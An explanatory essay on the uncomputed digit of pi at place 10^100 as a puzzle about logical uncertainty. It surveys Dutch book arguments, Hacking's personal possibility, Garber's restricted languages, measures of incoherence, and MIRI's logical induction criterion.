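# The uncomputed digit of pi as a puzzle about logical uncertainty

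## The puzzle and its origin

The uncomputed digit of pi is a standard example in the philosophy of probability. Pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, has a decimal expansion that begins 3.14159 and never ends or settles into a repeating cycle. The definition of pi fixes every digit, including the one at place 10^100 (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Whether that digit is a 7 doesn't depend on any coin toss or future event, but nobody has computed it. The puzzle is how confident a reasoner with limited computing power should be that the digit is a 7, and whether such a reasoner may bet on it.

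The obvious degree of confidence in any particular digit is 10 percent, because there are ten digits and no known reason to favour any of them. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer. It requires certainty about whatever follows from what one already knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. The American statistician L. J. Savage raised the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), and the philosopher Ian Hacking answered him the same year. The example later came to be used regularly on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

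### Credences, prices and Dutch books

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. One way to interpret it is as a price. If a ticket pays $1 when the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise, a reasoner with a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 would buy or sell the ticket for 10 cents. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), MIRI's main work on the subject, applies the same idea to a stock market with a share for every mathematical sentence.

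Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. For example, a coherent reasoner with credence 0.1 in "the digit is a 7" has credence 0.9 in "the digit is not a 7". The classic argument for coherence uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's own prices but together lose the reasoner money whatever happens. An incoherent reasoner might charge 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is not. A bookmaker who buys both for 90 cents collects $1, so the reasoner loses 10 cents whatever the digit is. Frank Ramsey (1931) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) used such arguments to support standard probability theory.

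Ten tickets at 10 cents each, one for every possible digit, are safe from that bookmaker because the prices add up to $1. The trouble is the kind of uncertainty they express. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of its output in two ways. The input may depend on a coin toss that they didn't see. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which they haven't worked out. Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because they can't find out how it landed without looking. Uncertainty about the digit is logical, meaning that it concerns what follows from things they already know, and they can resolve it just by thinking or calculating for longer.

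Probability theory handles the coin well. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a credence in a hypothesis after an observation, based partly on how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that nobody can supply that probability without knowing what the hypothesis implies. The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, knowledge of every logical consequence of what one knows. This idealisation is harmless for a hypothesis about coins, but it rules out uncertainty about a digit of pi, because the digit follows logically from the definition of pi.

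### Savage's remote digit

Savage was a defender of the theory of personal probability, for which the problem creates a difficulty. The theory treats probabilities as the credences of a particular person and derives them from postulates about what makes that person's choices coherent. In a passage that Hacking quotes, Savage imagined "a person required to risk money on a remote digit of π". To comply fully with the theory, Savage wrote, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The postulates require people to act on the logical implications of everything they know, and anyone who knows what pi is knows enough to determine the digit.

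A remote digit here is one too far along for the reasoner to compute before having to answer. Savage wanted to know whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would "entail paradox". He doesn't explain in the passage what the paradox would be, but one possibility is a regress. Deciding whether a digit is worth computing takes thought, so one would first have to decide whether that thought was worthwhile, and so on.

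Savage's passage is about waste, because the theory requires a person to spend a great deal of effort to win a small prize. It names no credence. Garrabrant and colleagues trace a different requirement to the same paper: when a reasoner knows nothing bearing on a mathematical claim, its credence should match the rate at which similar claims are true. They apply this to digits of pi to get roughly 10 percent for a 7, and add that a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit was a 9 would deserve suspicion. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the British statistician I. J. Good had seen before Savage, as early as 1950, that probability theory has trouble with logical facts.

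Hacking called the problem "entirely general". Pi is only a convenient example, and any consequence that a person has not yet drawn from what they know would do as well. He also mentioned an older, related puzzle, whether the block 777 occurs anywhere in pi. Philosophers of mathematics had argued over questions of this form since the 1920s, because a search through the digits can find a block but can never show that it is absent. The question about a remote digit is easier, because a long enough calculation would settle it either way. The block 777 is now known to occur in pi. In a sequence of random digits it first appears after 1,110 digits on average, and Yee and Kondo's *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* shows an occurrence much further out, at places 10,999,999,999,901 to 10,999,999,999,903.

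### How far the computations reach

As of late 2026, the record for computing pi is 314 trillion decimal digits. The technology site StorageReview set it at the end of 2025 on a single Dell server. *Can π generate itself?* (Razeto and Rossi, 2026) reports that the run took about 102 days and that the machine read and wrote more than 240 pebibytes of data (a pebibyte is a little over 10^15 bytes). Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) also gives 314 trillion in its text, though its headline gives 340 trillion. It lists the previous record, from April 2025, as 300 trillion.

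Place 10^100 is about 3 × 10^85 times further out than the current record. Google Cloud held the record in 2022 with 100 trillion digits, and the total roughly tripled in the next three and a half years. At that pace, the record would reach place 10^100 in about six centuries. The pace could not last that long, because the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms, and each would have to store 10^20 digits.

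One might hope to skip the earlier digits and go straight to the one that matters. In some bases this is possible. In the 1990s David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a formula now known by their initials, BBP:

π = Σ (1/16^k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], with k running over 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The base-16 digit at place n + 1 is the first digit of the fractional part of the sum multiplied by 16^n. For the terms up to k = n, only the remainder of 16^(n−k) on division by the denominator affects the fractional part, and repeated squaring finds these remainders quickly without handling large numbers. Later terms shrink by a factor of about 16 each time, so only a few are needed.

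The method needs hardly any memory, and people who compute pi use it to check their work. Yee and Kondo spent 94 days computing their 12.1 trillion digits and 46 hours verifying the result with a BBP-type formula due to Fabrice Bellard. Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher*, a page for users of the software behind these records, exempts pi from the usual requirement of a second full computation because this kind of check is available.

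The formula, however, is of little help with the puzzle. It works in base 16, and so in bases 2, 4 and 8, whose digits come from regrouping the same bits. It does not work in base 10, and a base-16 digit from the middle of the expansion doesn't determine any decimal digit. Plouffe and Bellard found ways to extract a single decimal digit with little memory, but the running time of Bellard's method grows roughly as the square of the digit's place, which makes it slower than computing all the digits in the ordinary way. Even in base 16, the formula requires about n terms to reach place n. A machine that handled 10^18 terms a second would need more than 10^64 times the present age of the universe to reach place 10^100.

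### Whether pi is normal

If calculation can't reach the digit, one might try to learn about the digits in general. A number is normal if every block of digits appears in its expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. In base 10, each digit then makes up a tenth of the expansion in the long run, each pair a hundredth, and each block of length k a fraction 10^−k. In the mathematics magazine Plus, Bailey compared this to throwing a fair ten-sided die.

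The first digit of pi to attract suspicion was 7. William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published 607 decimal places in 1853 after nearly two and a half years of work by hand, and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed a shortage of 7s. Samora (2026) reports in *The Afterlife of Pi* that there were 44, where an even spread would have about 61. A gap that large is unusual for a digit picked in advance, but in random sequences of this length at least one of the ten digits strays that far about one time in five. Shanks had also made mistakes, so some of the digits De Morgan counted were wrong.

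The modern evidence is much better. Razeto and Rossi cut the full 314 trillion digits, which are public, into blocks and used them as the coordinates of 22.4 trillion points in a square. If the digits behave randomly, the share of points inside a quarter circle should be pi divided by 4. The share they found gives an estimate for pi of 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. This is 1.4 standard errors from the true value, and random digits would produce a deviation at least this large about 17 percent of the time. They also counted the seven-digit blocks in each of the 628 files that hold the digits and found no bias.

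None of this is a proof, as Razeto and Rossi acknowledge, and the digits they tested are a tiny fraction of the first 10^100. Nobody has proved that pi is normal. *On Normality Preserving Operations* (September 2026) describes a proof for √2, e or pi as "a formidable problem". It is not even known whether 0 and 1 each make up half of the binary digits of √2, which is a much weaker claim about a simpler number. In 2006 the mathematician Isaac reduced this claim to a condition which implies, roughly, that changing the opening digits of a number never changes the long-run share of 1s in its square root. Stephan's *Isaac's Condition (TU) is false* (October 2026) gives a computer-checked disproof of the condition, which rules out his approach.

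There has been another kind of progress on pi. Cook (2026), in *Irrationality exponent of π*, reports that OpenAI published a proof in September that pi's irrationality exponent is 2, the value for almost all real numbers. The exponent measures how closely fractions can approximate a number relative to the size of their denominators. A long run of one repeated digit would give an unusually good approximation, so the theorem limits such runs. Far enough along, a run of 7s that starts just after place n cannot be much longer than n. This constrains the digits only very weakly, and some numbers with an exponent of 2 contain no 7s at all.

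Even a proof that pi is normal would not solve the puzzle. Normality concerns proportions in the infinite long run, so a normal number can have any digit at place 10^100. It could even have no 7s in its first 10^100 places.

### Which digit to ask about

LessWrong's reference page on logical uncertainty also uses the 10^100th digit, but asks whether it is odd, for which the intuitive credence is 0.5. The digit then serves as a logical coin, an uncomputed mathematical fact that takes the place of a coin toss. Asking whether the digit is odd and asking whether it is a 7 raise the same problem with different intuitive credences. The digit's position in the expansion matters more than which of these questions is asked.

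Another discussion on the site imagined someone calculating the trillionth decimal digit and checking whether it was odd or even, and suggested that a person who hasn't seen the result should give each a probability of one half. A commenter objected that people kept using this digit as an example and that it could be looked up. The commenter had looked it up, found a 2, and put the probability of an odd digit at about 0.05, to allow for a one-in-twenty chance of being confused. On this view, a good logical coin should be a fact that nobody has worked out or could easily work out, and it should not be so popular as an example that readers remember the answer.

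The commenter added that people had calculated the two-quadrillionth digit. This is true in binary, where BBP-type formulas work, but the two-quadrillionth decimal digit is more than six times as far out as the present record. Replacements suggested in the same discussion include the vigintillionth digit (place 10^63) and the parity of e^(3^^^3) rounded down, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s.

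The trillionth digit of pi would have worked for Savage in 1967, when the record was half a million digits. Today, someone who offers to bet on that digit may face an opponent who can look it up, though no opponent has the digit at place 10^100. The 87,653rd digit had already been in print for several years by 1967, and a laptop now finds it in well under a second. Garrabrant and colleagues can still use it because they ask only for a reader who doesn't personally know the answer and hasn't stopped to compute it. Whether a digit is remote depends on who is reasoning, with what tools, and by what deadline.

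## Whether a credence of 10 percent is incoherent

The case against the 10 percent credence is a short proof that a coherent reasoner is already certain of the right answer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the proof for the 87,653rd digit, and it works equally well for place 10^100.

### The proof from 1 + 1 = 2

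Suppose that the digit is in fact a 7.

1. The reasoner is certain that 1 + 1 = 2.
2. "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7".
3. If A implies B, a coherent reasoner is at least as confident of B as of A.
4. So a coherent reasoner is certain that the digit is a 7.

A coherent reasoner's credence that the digit is a 7 must be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, so a credence of 0.1 is incoherent either way.

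Step 3 follows from the axioms. When A implies B, B can be true either with A or without it. The credence in B is the sum of the credences in these two cases, and neither can be negative, so the credence in B can't be lower than the credence in A. For example, nobody should be more confident that a card is the ace of spades than that it is a spade.

Step 2 is harder to accept, partly because "implies" has two meanings. In the weaker one, a true statement implies every other true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that a hidden coin landed heads if it did. Nobody thinks a coherent reasoner must know how the coin landed. Step 3 needs the stronger meaning, in which A implies B if B is true in every logically possible case where A is. In this sense, "1 + 1 = 2" does not imply that the coin landed heads, since it could have landed tails, but it does imply the digit's value, which could not have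 been different.

The digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi, and "1 + 1 = 2" is shorthand for these. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes a coherent reasoner who is certain of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In effect, the reasoner spreads its credence over all the mathematical structures that satisfy the axioms. A provable statement is true in all of these structures, so it gets credence 1. The reasoner can be uncertain only about statements that the axioms leave open. This is rather odd, because the reasoner may have a credence of 0.6 in a statement that no proof from the axioms could settle, but not in a statement about a digit, which a routine calculation would settle.

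Savage's example is also fairly mild, because there is a known method for finding the digit. The axioms require the right answer even to questions for which, as Hacking noted, nobody knows a method or the person who has to decide has no access to one.

The proof is valid, so a defender of the 10 percent credence has to argue that a limited reasoner needn't be coherent in this sense. The dispute then depends on whether the usual argument for coherence, the Dutch book argument, applies to such a reasoner.

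### Two Dutch books

The reasoner will buy or sell the $1 ticket on a 7 for 10 cents. If the digit is not a 7, a bookmaker can sell the reasoner the ticket, and the reasoner loses 10 cents. If it is a 7, the bookmaker can buy the ticket and collect $1, and the reasoner loses 90 cents. One of these bets is a sure loss, because the digit can't change. That is enough for a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense, even if nobody can tell which bet it is. Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit the point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. A reasoner safe from every possible bookmaker must therefore be logically omniscient.

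Suppose a reasoner prices ten tickets, one for each possible digit, at 12 cents each. A bookmaker sells the reasoner the whole set for $1.20 and pays out $1 on the winning ticket. The reasoner loses 20 cents whichever digit is correct. The bookmaker can arrange this just by adding up the prices, without knowing anything about pi.

At 10 cents each, the same trade breaks even. The bookmaker has to know something about the digit to be sure of a profit. If he could rule out a 3, he would sell the ticket on 3 and keep the 10 cents. If he knew the digit, he would buy the winning ticket, sell the other nine, and make $1.80.

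The axioms classify both sets of prices as incoherent, but the Dutch book argument is much more persuasive against the 12-cent tickets. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), describes the bookmaker of the classic argument as knowing no more than the reasoner about matters of fact and needing only the logical and mathematical skill to spot the incoherence. This is why the loss looks like evidence of a fault in the reasoner's thinking. With a remote digit, the bookmaker would need to have done a calculation that no machine can finish. Losing to someone who had somehow done it would be no more evidence of such a fault than losing a bet on a coin toss to someone who had seen the coin.

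Refusing all bets doesn't help. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out a parallel argument, due to the philosopher James Joyce, that involves no money. It penalises credences for their distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, and rules out any credences that some alternative is certain to beat. If the penalty is the squared distance, the penalty for a credence of 0.1 in a 7 is 0.01 if the digit is something else and 0.81 if it is a 7. A credence of 0 is certain to do better if the digit is not a 7, and a credence of 1 is certain to do better if it is. So there is again a better alternative, but nobody can say which one it is.

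### What a person has not ruled out

Hacking answered Savage in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967. He started from the fact that a bet pays only when someone finds out the answer. Bettors care about what they know and what they can discover, and it makes no difference to them whether the missing fact is logical or empirical. A man guessing the products of binary numbers could find the answers by multiplying, and a passenger guessing stops on the Underground could look them up on a map. Under the standard theory, the passenger may be unsure but the man may not, although both could find out what they don't know.

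In the form that Eells gives the axioms of probability, no credence is below 0, a claim has credence 1 if its negation is not logically possible, and credences in two claims add up if it is not logically possible for both to be true. Hacking's remedy was to replace "logically possible" with "personally possible". Roughly, something is personally possible for you if you don't know that it is false.

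For this to work, a person must be able to know an argument's premises without knowing its conclusion. Hacking allowed that a man might know p, know that p implies q, know how to draw the inference, and still not know q, "simply because he has not thought of putting them together". Otherwise anyone who knew the axioms of logic and the rule for applying them would know every theorem, and so be logically omniscient. He also attached credences to sentences rather than propositions. Two logically equivalent sentences are usually taken to express the same proposition, so a theory about propositions can't describe someone who accepts one sentence and doubts the other.

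In Pettigrew's precise version of the idea, each personally possible world assigns 1 or 0 to every sentence under consideration, and a person's credences must be a weighted average of these assignments. Someone who knows only that the digit is one of the numbers from 0 to 9 has ten such worlds. Equal weights give a credence of 0.1 in each digit, so that is acceptable, but no weights give 0.12 in each, because the ten credences must add up to 1. The revised axioms therefore separate the harmless tickets from the foolish ones. They don't single out 10 percent, though, since they also allow a credence of 0.5 in a 7, with the rest shared among the other digits.

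Pettigrew's argument about which worlds should count starts from the principle that it is irrational to choose an option if another is better in every relevant world. If only the actual world were relevant, every losing bet would be irrational. Including every metaphysically possible world is still too harsh. The American activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no metaphysically possible world in which they are different men, but someone who has never heard this isn't irrational to allow that they might be. Pettigrew thinks that using only logically possible worlds makes the same mistake of judging people as if they knew more than they do.

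### The danger of asking too little

Eells agreed that the standard axioms were too demanding but called Hacking's "much too weak". In Hacking's revised Dutch book argument, the bookmaker is allowed to know no more than the reasoner, and so can't exploit an incoherence the reasoner hasn't noticed. On this reading, rationality requires only that you not know you are incoherent. For example, a person selling tickets at 12 cents would be rational until they added up the prices.

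Pettigrew's version is less vulnerable. Once the seller has ruled out worlds with two digits in the same place, or with none, the 12-cent prices break the rule whether or not the seller adds them up. But the version still puts very few constraints on someone who has done no thinking. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person has credences in A, B and a third sentence that is in fact "A or B". Until they notice how the third sentence is built, all eight combinations of true and false are personally possible, and any credences are allowed, even a lower credence in "A or B" than in A. When they notice, four combinations remain, and their credence in "A or B" can't be lower than their credence in A or in B, or higher than the sum of the two. If they also learn that A and B can't both be true, it has to equal the sum. Because the rules get stricter as the person thinks, it might seem that people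 can stay rational by not thinking.

To answer this objection, Pettigrew uses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. You can criticise people for not reasoning when the expected benefit to their decisions outweighs the time and effort of reasoning. Adding ten prices takes a few seconds and can save 20 cents. For a reasoner with unlimited computing power, logical reasoning takes no time or effort, and Pettigrew accepts that such a reasoner should be logically omniscient. That reasoner would have no excuse for a credence of 10 percent. This answers much of the objection well, but the expected benefit depends on the person's existing credences. Someone who is confident that a problem contains no surprises will see little point in checking it.

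Eells wanted a standard that people couldn't set for themselves. He suggested that which logical facts a rational person must see, and which they may miss, should depend on how complex the facts are, or that rationality should come in degrees. He left the measure of complexity for others to develop. Such a measure would presumably give the results we want for the tickets, since a sum of ten prices is simple and the digit at place 10^100 is out of reach. The 87,653rd digit is a harder case, because it is trivial to find with a laptop but hopeless by hand.

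### Betting on a report

*What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, compares three strategies for using probabilities in mathematics. Its example is the sixth decimal digit of pi. We know this digit is 2 (3.141592), so we can see exactly what each strategy does with a credence of 10 percent.

One strategy uses Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who does the mathematics and reports the result. The reasoner has a credence of 10 percent in "the assistant will report a 7". This credence can be coherent because the claim is about what somebody will do, which no theorem settles.

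But the original question was about the digit. A coherent reasoner is already certain that the sixth digit is a 2. If this reasoner also gives a credence of 10 percent to each possible report, it must think the assistant is 90 percent likely to be wrong. Most people who are unsure of the digit trust the assistant but don't know what it will report, and no coherent set of credences about both the digit and the report can express that.

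A defender can answer that bets on mathematics always depend on a report. They pay out on the result of a calculation that both sides accept, not on the digit itself, so a reasoner could have credences about the result and none about the digit. This seems right for tickets, but it is less convincing for a mathematician who has doubts about a conjecture and isn't wondering what any assistant will say.

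### A weaker logic

Another strategy is to require the reasoner to follow only part of logic. Garber developed it in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) for a problem in the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades about an irregularity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's theory of gravitation explained it, and the explanation counted in the theory's favour. Standard probability theory can't account for this, because evidence that already has credence 1 cannot raise the credence in anything. Garber's solution was that scientists had learned something new, that the theory implied the irregularity. But a logically omniscient scientist would have known this as soon as the theory was stated.

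Garber therefore described a reasoner with a small language, made up of basic sentences joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner must be certain of every tautology in this language, meaning every sentence that is true because of how these words connect its parts. But the reasoner may doubt "the theory implies the evidence", because it counts as a basic sentence, whatever its inner structure. "The digit is a 7" can be a basic sentence too. If the reasoner is certain that exactly one of the ten digit sentences is true, the credences in them must add up to 1, and 10 percent each is coherent. Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal also confines a person's reasoning at a given time to a restricted language.

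Eells objects that Garber's rule requires the reasoner to be certain of every tautology, even those too long for anyone to recognise, but allows doubt about "for all x, if Fx then Fx" because it treats that as a basic sentence. For an extreme example, suppose an engineer designed a circuit of and, or and not gates that calculates the 87,653rd digit of pi. A sentence that describes the whole circuit and gives its correct output would be an enormous tautology. Garber's reasoner must be certain of that sentence, but may have a credence of 10 percent in the short sentence that states the same digit.

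One can reply on Garber's behalf that the small language is meant to model a particular problem. To price ten tickets, a reasoner needs only ten basic sentences and a few easy tautologies, and does not have to consider the circuit. This reply works for the example, but someone still has to choose a language whose tautologies are easy enough, and that choice requires the kind of judgement about complexity that Eells wanted a theory to supply.

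### Measuring the incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane preferred to keep the ordinary axioms, admit that a credence of 10 percent violates them, and measure by how much. For a claim that mathematics settles, the measure is |c − P|, where c is the reasoner's credence and P is the only coherent credence, either 0 or 1. A credence of 0.1 that the sixth digit is a 2 has a score of 0.9, and a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 has a score of 0.1. A credence of 0.1 that the digit at place 10^100 is a 7 also has a score of either 0.9 or 0.1, but nobody knows which. These scores match the losses in the betting argument, which are 90 cents and 10 cents on a $1 ticket.

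This is the most candid of the three strategies. It doesn't swap the digit for a report, and it needs no special logic. It also gives Eells a version of the degrees he asked for, but they don't correspond very well to how reasonable a person is being. Against a bookmaker who knows the digit, the ten tickets at 10 cents lose $1.80 and the ten at 12 cents lose $1.96. The losses differ by only 16 cents, even though nobody can improve on the 10-cent prices in practice and simple addition shows that the 12-cent prices are wrong.

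The score would also be a bad target. If the reasoner treats a 7 as one possibility in ten, a credence of 0.1 has an expected score of 0.18, while certainty that the digit is not a 7 has an expected score of 0.10. The reasoner would therefore get a better (lower) expected score by being dogmatic. Squared distances reverse the order, giving 0.09 for the credence of 0.1 and 0.10 for certainty. A defender can fairly say that the measure was meant to record the size of a violation, and that choosing a credence is a separate task.

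The measure leaves out how much the bookmaker has to know. A bookmaker who can add but can't compute the digit wins 20 cents from the 12-cent tickets but has no sure profit from the 10-cent ones. Hacking and Eells had both called for a weaker Dutch book requirement, and Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by limiting the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can work out efficiently.

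## Where the 10 percent comes from

Limiting the bookmaker removes an objection to a credence of 10 percent but gives no reason to hold it. A credence of 50 percent that the digit is a 7 can be just as safe from a bookmaker who can only add. The usual reason for preferring 10 percent is that about a tenth of pi's digits seem to be 7s. A reasoner who relies on this has to choose which digits to count and explain why a frequency should determine the credence about a single digit that either is or isn't a 7.

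### Digits one knows equally little about

A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the 1,253,725,569th digit of pi proposed a rule for deciding how likely it is to be a 7. You leave out every digit of pi that you know more or less about than the one in question, and treat the rest as repetitions of one experiment. Your credence in a 7 is the share of 7s among them. You can ignore the digit's exact place unless knowing it would change your answer. The participant compared this to tossing a coin, which would land the same way every time if someone repeated the toss exactly. People arrive at one half only by grouping together tosses whose differences they can't use.

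The comparison is fair, but the rule is hard to apply literally. It covers only digits the reasoner doesn't know, so the reasoner can't count the 7s among them. The evidence for 10 percent is the 314 trillion computed digits, which the rule excludes for anyone who has looked at them. Applying the rule therefore requires assuming that the unknown digits resemble the known ones. The digit at place 10^100 also belongs to several classes. It is a digit of pi, a digit at a place that is a power of ten, and a digit that people like to use as an example. The share of 7s may differ between these classes.

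The choice of class can make a large difference. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, considered the numbers 3^3, 3^^3, 3^^^3 and so on, where each new operation repeats the one before. The first two are 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The third is an exponential tower of more than seven trillion 3s, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. Treating the nine possible digits alike, since a number can't start with 0, gives a 1 a credence of about 11 percent. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and about 30.1 percent of powers of 3 provably start with a 1, so the paper recommends a credence of 30.1 percent.

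Its second condition is that the frequency is the right credence only if no quick calculation can pick out part of the sequence where the frequency is different. For example, if every second number in the sequence started with a 1, someone who knew this should no longer give each number a 30.1 percent chance of starting with a 1. This improves on the LessWrong rule because it depends on what one can compute in the time available rather than on a judgement about what one "knows".

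### Updating on proofs

Updating on proofs is a poor way to avoid choosing a class. The reasoner would start with some credence in every mathematical sentence and use Bayes' theorem to update whenever it sees a proof. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing a reasoner smaller than the world it reasons about, explains why this works badly. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computer program can produce coherent credences that fit all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A reasoner that runs on a computer therefore starts out in conflict with some theorems, and as it updates on proofs, its credences swing back and forth rather than steadily improving.

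Suppose, for example, that the reasoner has a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 and 0.5 in an unrelated false claim X. It then sees a proof of "if X, the digit is a 7", which is true because X is false. This eliminates the cases where X is true and the digit is not a 7, which held 0.45 of the credence, so the credence in a 7 rises to 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. A proof of "if the digit is a 7, then Y", where Y is an unrelated true claim with a credence of 0.5, would instead lower it from 0.1 to about 0.05. A later proof that X is false, or that Y is true, reverses the change, but by then other theorems of the same kind may have arrived. The credence therefore depends on the order of the proofs, although none of them provides information about the digit.

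Demski and Garrabrant accept that a well-chosen starting point can work in a restricted domain. For pi, one could start with ten equally likely values at each place, but then the 10 percent is simply assumed. They also suggest ignoring most Dutch books and counting only bets based on consequences that someone can compute quickly. They state this idea in general terms, without using the digit of pi. Logical induction is the detailed version of it.

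### The rules of the market

Garrabrant and colleagues define logical induction in terms of a reasoner that revises its credences each day and must trade bets at prices equal to those credences. The definition has five parts.

1. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price for a $1 ticket on every sentence of a formal language.
2. A separate process publishes theorems slowly. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
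3. A trader is a rule that takes the day and the prices so far and produces orders to buy and sell. It must be efficiently computable, so the number of steps it needs on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
4. Each day, one values the trader's cash and tickets under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. Each result is a plausible net worth.
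5. A trader exploits the reasoner if, over all days, its plausible net worth never falls below some fixed floor but has no ceiling.

A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on it makes 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the reasoner.

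Orders must also change continuously with prices. Otherwise a trader could profit at any price from a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by buying it below 50 cents and selling it at 50 cents or above. If its orders change gradually, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate prices that meet this criterion. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single firm, limits how much each can lose, and searches every day for prices at which the firm can make at most a tiny profit.

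The criterion rules out pricing all ten tickets at 12 cents indefinitely. A trader who knows only that exactly one of the ten digits is correct could sell a complete set every day at a 20-cent profit, so the total price of a set must approach $1 over time. But this limit on the total alone still allows a price of 50 cents for the ticket on 7.

### Selling tickets at 15 cents

Suppose a new claim that some remote digit is a 7 appears each day, 10 percent of these claims are true, and the reasoner always prices a ticket at 15 cents. A trader that sells these tickets receives 15 cents for each one and pays out $1 if the claim is true. After 1,000 settled tickets, it has received $150 and paid out about $100.

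However, tickets may take a very long time to settle. If the trader sells one every day while the proofs fall further behind, it will eventually have 1,000 unsettled tickets. It is consistent with the published theorems that all 1,000 digits are 7s, in which case the trader would lose $850. This possible loss grows with the number of unsettled tickets, so the trader's net worth has no lower bound, and its sales don't count as exploitation however good the odds are.

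The trader in the proof therefore sells one ticket at a time and waits for the theorems to settle it before selling another. A long wait doesn't matter, because exploitation has no deadline. Checking whether a ticket has settled could take too long, so the trader spends a limited number of steps on this each day and sometimes detects a settlement late. To keep its orders continuous, it could sell nothing at 12.5 cents or less, a whole ticket at 15 cents or more, and a fraction in between.

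But a trader that waits sells on only some of the days, and 7s might be unusually common on those days. The theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that the claims are pseudorandom with frequency p relative to the reasoner. This means that a share p of the claims is true, in the long run, in every infinite subsequence that an efficiently computable rule can pick out. The rule may use the reasoner's own prices, and it may give each claim a weight between 0 and 1 instead of simply choosing or rejecting it. Write w_i for the weight of claim i, and let T_i be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then

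(w_1T_1 + … + w_nT_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

must approach p for every such set of weights whose sum grows without limit.

The theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies, applies when an efficient program can write out the claims and each can be proved or disproved. If the claims are also pseudorandom with frequency p, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches p as n grows. If prices were 5 cents too high on infinitely many days, the patient seller would exploit the reasoner, and a patient buyer would do so if they were 5 cents too low.

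This is a much better answer to the problem of choosing a class, because the reasoner doesn't have to decide which digits are alike. If some efficient rule could find a group of digits with a higher proportion of 7s than the rest, the sequence would not be pseudorandom, and a trader could make money from the difference.

### Which digits count as remote

*Logical Induction* says in its introduction that, if late digits of pi are hard to predict, the credence that the nth digit is a 7 will be about 10 percent for large n. If the market takes up one digit a day, late digits are too easy to predict, because a program can compute the nth digit in a number of steps polynomial in n. A trader can therefore work out each digit, then buy if it is a 7 and sell if it isn't. As a result, the price on day n approaches $1 if the digit is a 7 and $0 if it isn't.

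Two other theorems in the paper confirm this. By Provability Induction, if an efficient program can list a sequence of provable claims, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The claims "the nth digit is d", with the correct d each time, form such a sequence. Persistence of Knowledge applies directly to the tickets on a 7. If an efficient program can compute their eventual prices, the actual prices from day n onwards get close to them.

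The main part of the paper therefore uses the digit at place Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. In its usual form, the function has three rules:

- Ack(0, n) = n + 1
- Ack(m, 0) = Ack(m − 1, 1)
- Ack(m, n) = Ack(m − 1, Ack(m, n − 1)) when m and n are both above 0.

Ack(1, 1) is 3, Ack(2, 2) is 7 and Ack(3, 3) is 61, so the digits of pi in those places are easy to look up. But Ack(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. The claims stay short because they give the place by a formula, but checking them soon becomes infeasible.

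The digit at place 10^100 doesn't appear in this sequence. A more natural sequence is the digits at places 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where it is the 100th member. The place number in the nth claim is just a 1 followed by n zeros, but the known methods for finding the digit take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

Only the traders have to be efficient. The reasoner may take far longer to compute its prices, and because these places are less remote than the Ackermann ones, it may take long enough to calculate the digit at place 10^n. If its prices reflected that digit, a rule that used them could pick out the 7s, and the sequence would not be pseudorandom relative to that reasoner. For the powers of ten, one has to assume that this doesn't happen.

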